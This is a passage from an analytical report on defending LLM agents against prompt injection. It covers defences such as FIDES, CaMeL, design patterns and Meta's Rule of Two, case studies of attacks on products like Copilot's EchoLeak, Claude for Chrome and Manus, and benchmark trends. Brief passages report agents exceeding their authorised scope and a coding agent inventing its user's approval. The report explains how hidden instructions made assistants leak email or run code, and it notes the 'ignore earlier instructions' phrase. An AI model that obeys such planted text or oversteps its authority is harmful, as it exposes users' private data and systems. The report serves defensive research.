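If the treasurer, secretary and chair may read the budget, and the secretary, chair and auditor may read the meeting notes, then only the secretary and chair may read a report based on both. Anyone who could have altered either source could have influenced the report.

The experiments used a simpler integrity label that marked data as trusted or untrusted. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. It doesn't stop an injection from triggering a message, but it limits what the message can reveal and to whom.

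FIDES's planning model chooses one action at a time, whereas CaMeL plans everything in advance. The software hides untrusted results behind variable names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a separate model without tools extract something from it. It can also read the variable's contents itself, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the policies may block later actions.

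For some tasks, the planning model needs only a small piece of information. For example, it can decide whether to add an event to a calendar based on whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict that information to a yes or no answer, and a policy can then let the model act on it. An attacker could make the answer wrong but couldn't fit a new command into it.

In the AgentDojo tests without policies, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. The security therefore came from the policies, and hiding data mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under them. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

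| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With the four settings weighted equally, average completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Completion fell in Banking and Slack because in more than 40% of their tasks the right next step depended on what the agent read, compared with 5–10% in the other two settings. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

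Some of the loss came from the model's poor use of variables, and that part should shrink as models improve. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 in place of GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better.

Two caveats apply to the finding of zero successful attacks. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they assumed correct labels and didn't test whether a company could supply them. They also excluded attacks that changed some text without altering the agent's actions or exposing confidential data.

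With correct labels and suitable policies, FIDES guarantees that the agent won't directly send confidential data to someone who shouldn't have it, or take a consequential action that its policy reserves for trusted contexts. It doesn't guarantee that the agent's information is true, or prevent someone from working out a secret by observing which tools the agent uses.

### Simpler ways to restrict an agent

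A developer can get some of this protection without tracking every value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
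|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Choose among those actions, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what the agent writes in an email it was already going to send |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for their own document |
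| Dual LLM | The planning model refers to untrusted results only by name | Change the value behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Influence the step that used the prompt |

These patterns suit different jobs. An action selector may be enough for a customer service bot that directs people to the right settings page. It wouldn't work for an agent that has to summarise web pages, because the model would never see the pages. Map-reduce works well for sorting invoices, since a malicious file can do little more than get itself misclassified as an invoice.

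Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a limit on the whole agent. Within a single session, an agent working without supervision may have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, for example through human approval. The rule is meant to stop attacks in which an attacker's text reaches the agent, the agent finds private data, and the data leaves the system.

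The garden's agent reads suppliers' emails, has the membership list and sends replies, so it has all three properties. The committee could let it read only messages from trusted people, take away its access to members' details, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. The last option would probably interfere least with its work.

The agent may also change its permissions during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that uses the internet, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This change must be one-way, because an injection from the internet could still be in the agent's context.

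If the garden's agent copied part of a supplier's email into its notes, an injection in the email could survive into a later session with different permissions. The committee would therefore have to treat the notes as untrusted too. Trusted senders pose a similar problem when they forward or quote someone else's text.

The Rule of Two is easy to explain and needs no special interpreter, but it aims to prevent only the most serious consequences of an injection. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's reply, or against the agent's own mistakes.

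### Sandboxes and narrow permissions

A sandbox limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Meta suggests running a research agent's browser in a sandbox that holds none of the user's logged-in sessions. An injection could still misdirect the research but couldn't use those sessions to get into the user's accounts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability. A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. If the garden's agent has the membership list inside its sandbox and can send email from there, the sandbox won't stop it from leaking the list.

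Narrow permissions limit what the agent may do with the systems it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. For instance, if the agent only needs to find an invoice in the garden's email account, read-only access would be safer than the account password, which would also let it send and delete emails.

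Developers can also narrow permissions for each task. In one AgentDojo defence, before reading any data, the model discards every tool that the user's request doesn't require. Costa and colleagues found that this reduced the number of successful injections from 152 to 20. Some attacks presumably still worked because the attacker's goal required the same tools as the user's. An agent that has to send an email needs an email tool, so narrowing the permission further means specifying the recipient or the content.

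### Do people notice dangerous requests?

A system can ask the user to approve each risky action, but people soon stop paying attention to the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

Better evidence comes from a test, reported by the blog Hyrax, in which people reviewing commands caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline.

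Anthropic responded in August 2026 by making automated review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. Anthropic says automated review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company sells the product it tested, but its comparison fits the test that Hyrax describes.

The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands and, like the filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked, might do worse against someone trying to fool it. So although automated review seems better than review by a tired person, it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that CaMeL does.

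People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of individual prompts. Users must have rejected some plans just because they wanted changes, so the higher rate doesn't show that people would spot an attack in a plan. Still, asking once about a whole plan should cause less fatigue than asking fifty times about single commands.

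Designs such as CaMeL could make this easier because they produce the whole program before the agent acts. A reviewer could see that the program sends a file to an address from the meeting notes. They couldn't see the address itself until the program had run that far, so a second check just before sending would still be useful.

### When the permitted action is the wrong one

An attacker who can't add an action may be able to misuse one already in the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call one form of this "branch steering" in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a study of agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

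Their planning model writes a program with branches for situations that might arise. If a cookie notice covers a web page, for example, the program closes the notice. The researchers showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could fool the reading model. The agent then clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site while following its program exactly.

Versions of the attacks got past both defences tested: comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to check the first. Stricter checks also rejected legitimate actions more often.

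Policies are less helpful here because a click has no fixed meaning. A policy can distinguish a payment from a calendar entry when each has its own tool. A click at a given point on the screen might close a window, delete a file or buy something, depending on what is there. The developer would first need a reliable way to determine what each click would do.

False information is a problem even when the agent takes no harmful action. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an instruction planted in an email makes the model reading it produce an empty summary. A subtler attacker could make the model leave out one complaint or report the wrong price. The agent would then send the false summary to the correct person through a permitted channel.

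A policy can require that important arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, come from trusted data, but a summary of untrusted emails has to draw on untrusted data. The agent could show where each claim came from, but the user would still have to judge whether the source was accurate.

Designs that trust the user's request are also vulnerable when the user unknowingly pastes an injection into it. Context minimisation can reduce the harm by deleting the request after an early step, but the injection can still affect that step.

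### Someone has to write the rules

People have to keep making decisions about labels and policies. The garden's committee would have to decide whether an email counts as trusted because a member sent it, whether the auditor may read every budget, and how large a payment the agent may make. An attack can succeed without breaking any rules if they are too loose, but if the rules are too strict, people will find the agent useless and may switch the rules off.

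Some rules also depend on the order of events. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks each action just before it runs, so the agent might analyse an incident at length before the check reveals that the plan has no approval step.

CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every state that the agent could reach, then tests rules such as:

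Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

In every reachable state, a disconnected computer must have approval. If the checker finds a path that breaks this rule, it returns the path, and the planning model tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

Nikolaou and colleagues also use a language model to turn written rules and requests into formal ones. This saves work, but the model can mistranslate a rule, just as a person can write one badly, and the checker only proves that the program follows the rule it was given.

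### Why strict designs fit general-purpose agents poorly

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They designed their patterns to prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. But people choose a general-purpose agent because they don't know in advance what they will ask it to do.

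A coding agent, for instance, reads an error message, changes the program, runs it and reads the next message. It may also have to follow conventions in a README file that someone else wrote. A planning model could plan all of this in advance only if it anticipated every likely error, and a developer who forbade actions influenced by untrusted text would be forbidding much of the agent's job.

In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, CaMeL's programs averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, compared with 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches for agents that use a screen. About half the steps in a program for a screen-using agent were alternatives that a given run never used.

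The researchers say their design retained up to 57% of the performance of a large closed model. This figure covers 109 tasks and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the design solved 28.4% of the tasks. Five attempts would help a real user only if there were a way to identify the successful one and the failed ones had done no harm.

In these experiments, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

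Developers may also find it hard to see how this effort improves security. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-agent test without CaMeL, so a company that relied on that benchmark would see only that CaMeL completed fewer tasks. Convenience is easier to measure. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted automated review, people using it submitted about 25% more code changes, though they chose to use it and may already have differed from those who didn't, which could explain part of the gap.

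Strict designs look more practical for narrow jobs with clearly defined tools, such as paying approved invoices or sorting applications. The losses they cause should also shrink as planning models improve, judging by the smaller losses for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

A general-purpose agent could apply strict rules only to its most dangerous actions. Under FIDES's approach, the garden's agent could read a supplier's web page and summarise it freely. The software would then treat the conversation as untrusted and block the agent from emailing the membership list, so the treasurer would have to start a new conversation or approve the message herself.

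## What do attacks on deployed products show?

Attacks on deployed products show that prompt injection works outside the laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly made commercial assistants leak private email or run an outsider's code, and vendors have fixed many of the flaws they reported. There is much less public evidence of criminals doing this to real victims. In the best-documented cases, the model following the wrong text was at most one of several faults, and the harness and the agent's permissions largely determined how much harm was possible.

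### Three grades of evidence

A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack is possible under conditions the researcher chose. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, for example, describes how instructions hidden in an email led Anthropic's browser agent to hand over a user's accounts on several platforms.

A flaw that the vendor confirms and patches is stronger evidence, because someone who knows the product's internals has agreed the problem is real. PromptArmor found such a flaw in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman fixed the flaw promptly.

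Neither kind of evidence shows that anyone was harmed. Evidence of harm would have to come from a criminal's attack on an actual victim, and descriptions of these cases often don't make that distinction clear. Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponizing a prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. The attack was carried out by researchers testing a real product, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

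### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built an attack that began with an ordinary email to an employee from outside the company. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email then made Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically loaded the address as an image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

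Reddy and Gujral describe three safeguards that failed in turn:

- A classifier that screens for injections let the email through because it read like a normal request to a colleague.
- A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise the format of this one.
- The software loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from anywhere.

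These failures were serious because Copilot had permission to read both an outsider's email and the company's private files while answering the same question. It is unclear whether role tracking also failed.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. Copilot now also strips such links and images from outside content, according to Reddy and Gujral. These measures make it harder to get data out, but they don't stop Copilot from following instructions in an email.

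*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Security had its new attack working. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says the same kind of leak had already appeared in a dozen products. Each product combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, a combination that Meta's Rule of Two is meant to prevent.

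### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). One team, Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, the extension that lets Claude read and act in a user's browser.

The extension had an earlier, related flaw called ClaudeBleed. The security company LayerX found that the extension trusted any script running on the claude.ai website, including scripts from other extensions, so another extension could send Claude any prompt. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

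Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The extension starts a task when it registers a click on a certain button, without checking whether a person or a script made the click. Manifold reported this in May. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked a version released on July 7 and found the check still missing.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs another extension in the user's browser that can run scripts on claude.ai. By default, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but Claude starts reading at once if the user has switched on "Act without asking". The Hacker News explains how a script could start these tasks but not how an attacker would collect what Claude read.

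Anthropic acknowledged the report a day after receiving it, then closed it, saying the ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem. There was no patch as of July 14.

The failure here was in the harness. Manifold got the same result with Opus, Sonnet and Fable, as one would expect when the model receives a legitimate task through the channel reserved for its user. Better role training wouldn't help, because a model that read role tags perfectly would still carry out the task.

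Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, but that label fits poorly because the attacker only chooses among prompts that Anthropic wrote. The label fits ClaudeBleed better, which let an attacker's own words reach Claude as a prompt.

### A late warning in Manus

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security company Salt Labs tested Manus, a general-purpose agent, by sending a hidden instruction to a Gmail account connected to it. Manus warned the user about the message, but the researchers concluded that it had started to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism interrupted it.

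Salt Labs then looked for something Manus would do before the mechanism reacted. They emailed harmless code in an unusual encoding, and Manus ran it on a server and warned the owner about the message only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty and says it has since been fixed.

Manus's check identified the attack, but the harness let the agent run content from the email before the check had finished. Checking the email first would have been safer, though an encoding that the check didn't recognise might still have got through. Running such code in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside would add a second protection. Salt Labs ran only a basic statement, so its test doesn't show what a real attacker could have reached.

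Role confusion may not have been necessary for this attack. According to Salt Labs, Manus was apparently trying to decode the message to display it, and in this case decoding the text meant running it. An agent can correctly treat an email as untrusted data and still decode it for a summary.

### Failures in other products

An audit of Comet, Perplexity's browser assistant, provides the clearest sign of failed role tracking. The security company Trail of Bits found that fake system instructions and fake user requests could make Comet retrieve private Gmail data and send it out. These fakes resemble the false statements of role that Ye and colleagues placed around a command in their agent experiment, so role confusion is a plausible cause. However, Trail of Bits also found that fake security mechanisms worked, and those may have persuaded the model rather than misled it about who was speaking.

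The security company Imperva found that the harness in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, passed shared contacts and location pins to the model without marking them as untrusted (summarised in Bansal, *Prompt Injection via vCards and Email Enables RCE and Data Exfiltration*). An attacker could use these to run code. The developers have patched the flaw.

An earlier flaw in Manus came from excessive permissions. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* shows that an injection could make the agent open its own machine to the internet, using a tool that it ran without human confirmation.

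A patch usually corrects one mistake in the software and leaves the agent with the same access. In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026) distinguishes implementation bugs from the authority an agent has while working. If the community garden's agent can read every member's email and send messages to anyone, an attacker still has a reason to look for another leak after one is fixed.

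### Injected text on the open web

Scans of the web show that most injection attempts are crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials and articles about the subject, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The table shows who placed them.

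| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as people posting job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, mostly in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Most of the text therefore came from people writing on their own sites. Many wanted to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect bots, and some wanted to improve their reputation. In a larger collection that included two other sources, the most common wording was an instruction to the model to return random numbers, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the collection.

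Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often injections work, in 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at a rate of up to 8%. The rate was only 0.2–1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure, which gives the model clues about where each piece of text came from.

Even if an agent followed 8% of injections, it would follow about one for every 1.5 million of these pages it read at random. But agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers can put their text where a particular agent will look. The search also relied on known phrases, so it could have missed web pages with injections written to avoid them, as the EchoLeak email was.

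Google ran a similar search on several monthly snapshots of the web, each with 2–3 billion pages. It found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of businesses and attempts to keep agents away. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but these looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

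Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. The snapshots also leave out most social media.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as slowly filling up with traps for agents. This is a fair description of the attempts, but it gives little indication of how many succeed.

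Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found some plainly criminal attacks, including pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 to an attacker's account or to buy a subscription. One scam advertisement, reported in December 2025, contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attempt has worked on a deployed ad checker.

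Unit 42 concludes that attackers are now using indirect injection in attacks. However, it has little information about which attacks succeed, so it rates their severity by what the attacker wanted. It would rate a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as "critical" even if no agent would obey it. Such attempts at destruction made up 14.2% of the cases, and attempts to make a model produce irrelevant output 28.6%.

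### Tools for sale

Criminals have started selling tools that write prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found them on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. An invitation can appear in someone's calendar before they accept it, so an agent might read the instructions while summarising the day's meetings.

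Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes these tools as experimental. It doubts that agents would process the hidden text in one of the PDFs as the seller intended, and it gives no success rates. It also suggests that criminals have been slow to target agents because deceiving people still works well. The adverts show that sellers expect a market, but they are weak evidence that the tools work.

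Google, Unit 42 and Proofpoint describe attempts and tools but identify no confirmed victims. There may still be victims, because some of these attacks are hard to notice.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of recorded incidents depends on much more than how easily a model can be fooled. Roughly:

recorded incidents = agents in use × attacks per agent × success rate × share of successes that someone notices and reports

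If the number of agents grew tenfold while the attack success rate fell to a fifth of its earlier level, the count of known successful attacks would double although each agent had become safer. The count would fall without any improvement in safety if victims noticed fewer attacks.

Counts of vulnerabilities have a similar problem because they depend on how hard researchers look. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a report on a vulnerable AI tool every day. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules among the products he had covered by the middle of the month. A chart of disclosures would show a surge that month, and much of it would come from his reports.

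Bug bounties can distort the figures in either direction. Paying for flaws encourages people to find and report them, as with Manus, and declining to pay can discourage them. In November 2025, Google listed data theft and code execution through injections in Antigravity, its coding tool, as known issues, which Willison noted made them ineligible for rewards. Researchers then had less reason to report further examples, though the weakness remained.

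Some flaws are missing from the usual records. EchoLeak has an entry in the CVE system, the public register of software vulnerabilities, but The Hacker News found no entry for the forged click in Claude for Chrome and no advisory from Anthropic. Any count of flaws also depends on whether ClaudeBleed and the forged click are treated as one problem, as Anthropic's handling of the reports suggests, or two.

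Severity scores can vary with the scorer and the user's settings, so they don't settle how much each case should count. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Manifold scored the forged click 7.7 by default and 9.6 when the user has switched on "Act without asking".

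Successful attacks may leave victims with little to report. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention the email. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, a hidden instruction in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail and send out what it found. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in controlled tests. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring of its own computers might not show anything. A company that finds such a leak may also choose not to disclose it.

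During 2026, agents also exceeded their authorised scope in incidents that involved no injected text, and these should not be counted as prompt injection. The same applies when a model invents its user's approval, as Claude Code did with Dwyer's article. These failures can be just as harmful as prompt injection, and limiting an agent's permissions can also help with them, but a filter for injected instructions would not have caught them.

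## Are these vulnerabilities shrinking?

Prompt injections succeed less often against the best closed models than they did in 2025, and experts now need hours instead of minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the best-protected ones. But some new models are easier to attack than their predecessors, and attackers who adapt succeed much more often than the attacks used in fixed tests. Total harm could also rise even if each model becomes safer.

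### Three ways to measure progress

Shrinking can mean that each attempt succeeds less often, that an attacker needs more effort to succeed for the first time, or that attacks do less harm overall. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse.

Suppose each attempt costs an attacker *c* and has an independent chance *p* of succeeding. The expected cost of a first success is then

effort = *c* / *p*

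If training lowers *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average instead of 100. But if a new tool makes each attempt ten times cheaper over the same period, the attacker spends no more than before.

Total harm depends on the number of exposures, meaning the occasions on which an agent reads text that an attacker has planted:

harm = exposures × *p* × average damage per success

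With a million exposures and a 1% success rate, about 10,000 attacks succeed. If exposures rise to ten million while the success rate falls to 0.1%, the number of successful attacks stays the same. The average damage per successful attack can also change. If the community garden's committee lets its agent pay invoices as well as summarise web pages, a successful injection will do more damage, even if injections are no more likely to succeed.

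Most published figures give the success rate for one attempt or a fixed number of attempts. Government testers at UK AISI instead measure how much effort an attack takes. None of the figures below measure total harm, and counts of reported incidents are a poor substitute.

### What developers report about injection

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but they change the tests so often that few figures from different cards are comparable. The table covers Gray Swan's prompt injection tests and marks each point where the test changed. Its figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

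| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – |
| **Break: new test** | | | | |
| Indirect injection, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | – | 5.5% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 5.9% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | – | – | 2.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 20.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 20.0% |
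| | Muse Spark (Meta) | – | – | 16.5% |
| **Break: larger set of attacks** | | | | |
| Indirect injection, 1,810 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra (safeguards on) | – | – | 8.5% |

The first row comes from The Decoder. The middle group comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan is an outside firm, but the developers choose which results to publish.

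The success rate of attacks against Claude fell from 33.6% on an older test to 2.0% on a newer one in less than a year, even though the later figure allows more attempts. Some of that fall may come from the change of test. TechFeed, a Japanese news service relaying another outlet's account, reported that Anthropic dropped the older test because its models had nearly reached a perfect score. If so, Claude did improve a great deal on that test.

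GPT-5.6 Sol appears on both sides of the second break, at 20.0% and 27.0%. This suggests the larger set of attacks is harder to resist, so it would be wrong to compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%. The comparison between Sol and Astra is also uncertain, because OpenAI says it tested Astra with safeguards enabled but doesn't say the same of Sol.

The whole improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could come from fixing one weak scenario. TechFeed says the test covers 28 scenarios. If the result is an average over them, as in the Astra card, Opus 4.8's rate of 5.5% means an attacker breaks about 1.5 scenarios within 15 attempts, and Opus 5's rate of 2.0% means about 0.6.

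Results for particular settings are even harder to compare across models. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. It also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts at coding tasks, or 2.09% with safeguards. The increase could mean that Claude became much worse at resisting injections in code, but a stronger attacker or different tasks could also explain it.

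For attacks in the browser, VentureBeat reports a 31% success rate against Opus 4.8 before safeguards, while Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. That would be a large improvement if both results excluded safeguards, but the Opus 5 result may include them.

A model can also improve on one test and not on others. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test. But it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model, in coding and computer-use safety tests.

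OpenAI's own test results are similarly uneven. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when injections came directly through the chat but failed more often when they came through tools. For Astra, OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had almost stopped failing them. That makes sense for a developer looking for remaining weaknesses, but outsiders can no longer use those tests to compare new models with earlier ones.

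### What outside researchers find

Independent tests also show improvement, though often less of it. Ye and colleagues say that models have improved only somewhat since late 2025, when human attackers succeeded almost every time against the leading ones. They cite a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. The drop from nearly 100% doesn't measure progress, because the attackers changed from people to programs. Ye and colleagues expect people who adapt their attacks to do better than those programs.

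Another paper from the same month, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), gives a very different rate for GPT-5.4. Indirect attacks succeeded 58.1% or 59.1% of the time, depending on the harness. GPT-5.2, the previous version tested, had rates of 66.2% and 65.0%, so the model had improved by six to eight percentage points. The two papers' figures for GPT-5.4 differ by about four times that much.

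*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. These attacks succeeded 20.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 11.1% against Sonnet 4.5.

*Divide and Inject* (2026), which studies injections split into fragments, reports larger falls. In one experiment, the average attack success rate in a Slack setting fell from 88.9% for GPT-4.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.1 and zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. In an email setting, it fell from 70.4% to 66.7% and then 37.0%. On GitHub, it rose from 40.7% to 44.4%, then fell to 7.4%. The underlying rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each average probably comes from about 27 attacks. That is enough to show a large improvement in Slack, but too few to draw firm conclusions about small changes.

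Newer models aren't always more robust. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded in 41.9% of runs against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The two models come from different developers, so the result doesn't show that Google's models got worse. Measured success rates also depend on the scoring method. For attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 3.2% when a language model judged success and 11.4% under a set of fixed rules.

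*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows most clearly why trends measured with fixed attacks can mislead. It tested seven models on 1,024 browsing tasks, first with the original injection and then with up to 64 attempts in total, stopping at the first success. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded against five of the models.

| Model | Original injection | After adapting | Goal: change the answer | Goal: change something in an application |
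|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Kimi K2 looked more robust than Sonnet 5 against the original injections, but did far worse after the attacker adapted. A developer could therefore move a model from the worst value in the second column to the best without making it any harder for a real attacker to exploit.

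Public competitions avoid part of this problem because entrants can adapt their attacks to current models. UK AISI says a large competition it ran with Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in agents, but that total can't show a trend without the number of attempts and a comparable earlier contest. Later contests have different scenarios, prizes and entrants. Organisers could make the results easier to compare by including the same old model each time, much as GPT-5.6 Sol links the two Gray Swan tests. If the attack success rate against the old model rose, that would suggest the attacks had become stronger or the tasks easier to exploit.

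Gray Swan's fixed tests use attacks from such contests. The attacks in the Astra card date from the first four months of 2026, and OpenAI didn't release Astra until September, so competitors had no chance to adapt them to it. This gives a new model like Astra an advantage over the models they were attacking.

### Developers and open weights

Differences between developers are often larger than differences between generations. Attacks in DTap succeeded 9.5–12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 58–59% against GPT-5.4. On this test, switching from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 improved protection much less than switching to Claude.

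Open-weight models are not always more vulnerable to injection than closed ones. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, the open-weight GLM-5 had an attack success rate of 12.9%, close to Sonnet 4.5 and well below Sonnet 4. In BrowseSafe++, both open-weight models did very badly against adapted attacks, but so did the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Open-weight models also differ in how much effort a successful attack takes. *IterInject* (2026) let an attacker keep revising its injections and counted the tries it needed to succeed, as a rough measure of effort. The attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 237 of 248 cases, after 1.6 tries on average, and against GLM-5.1 in 86 cases, after 6.2 tries on average. These averages include only the successes, so they understate how much harder GLM-5.1 was to attack.

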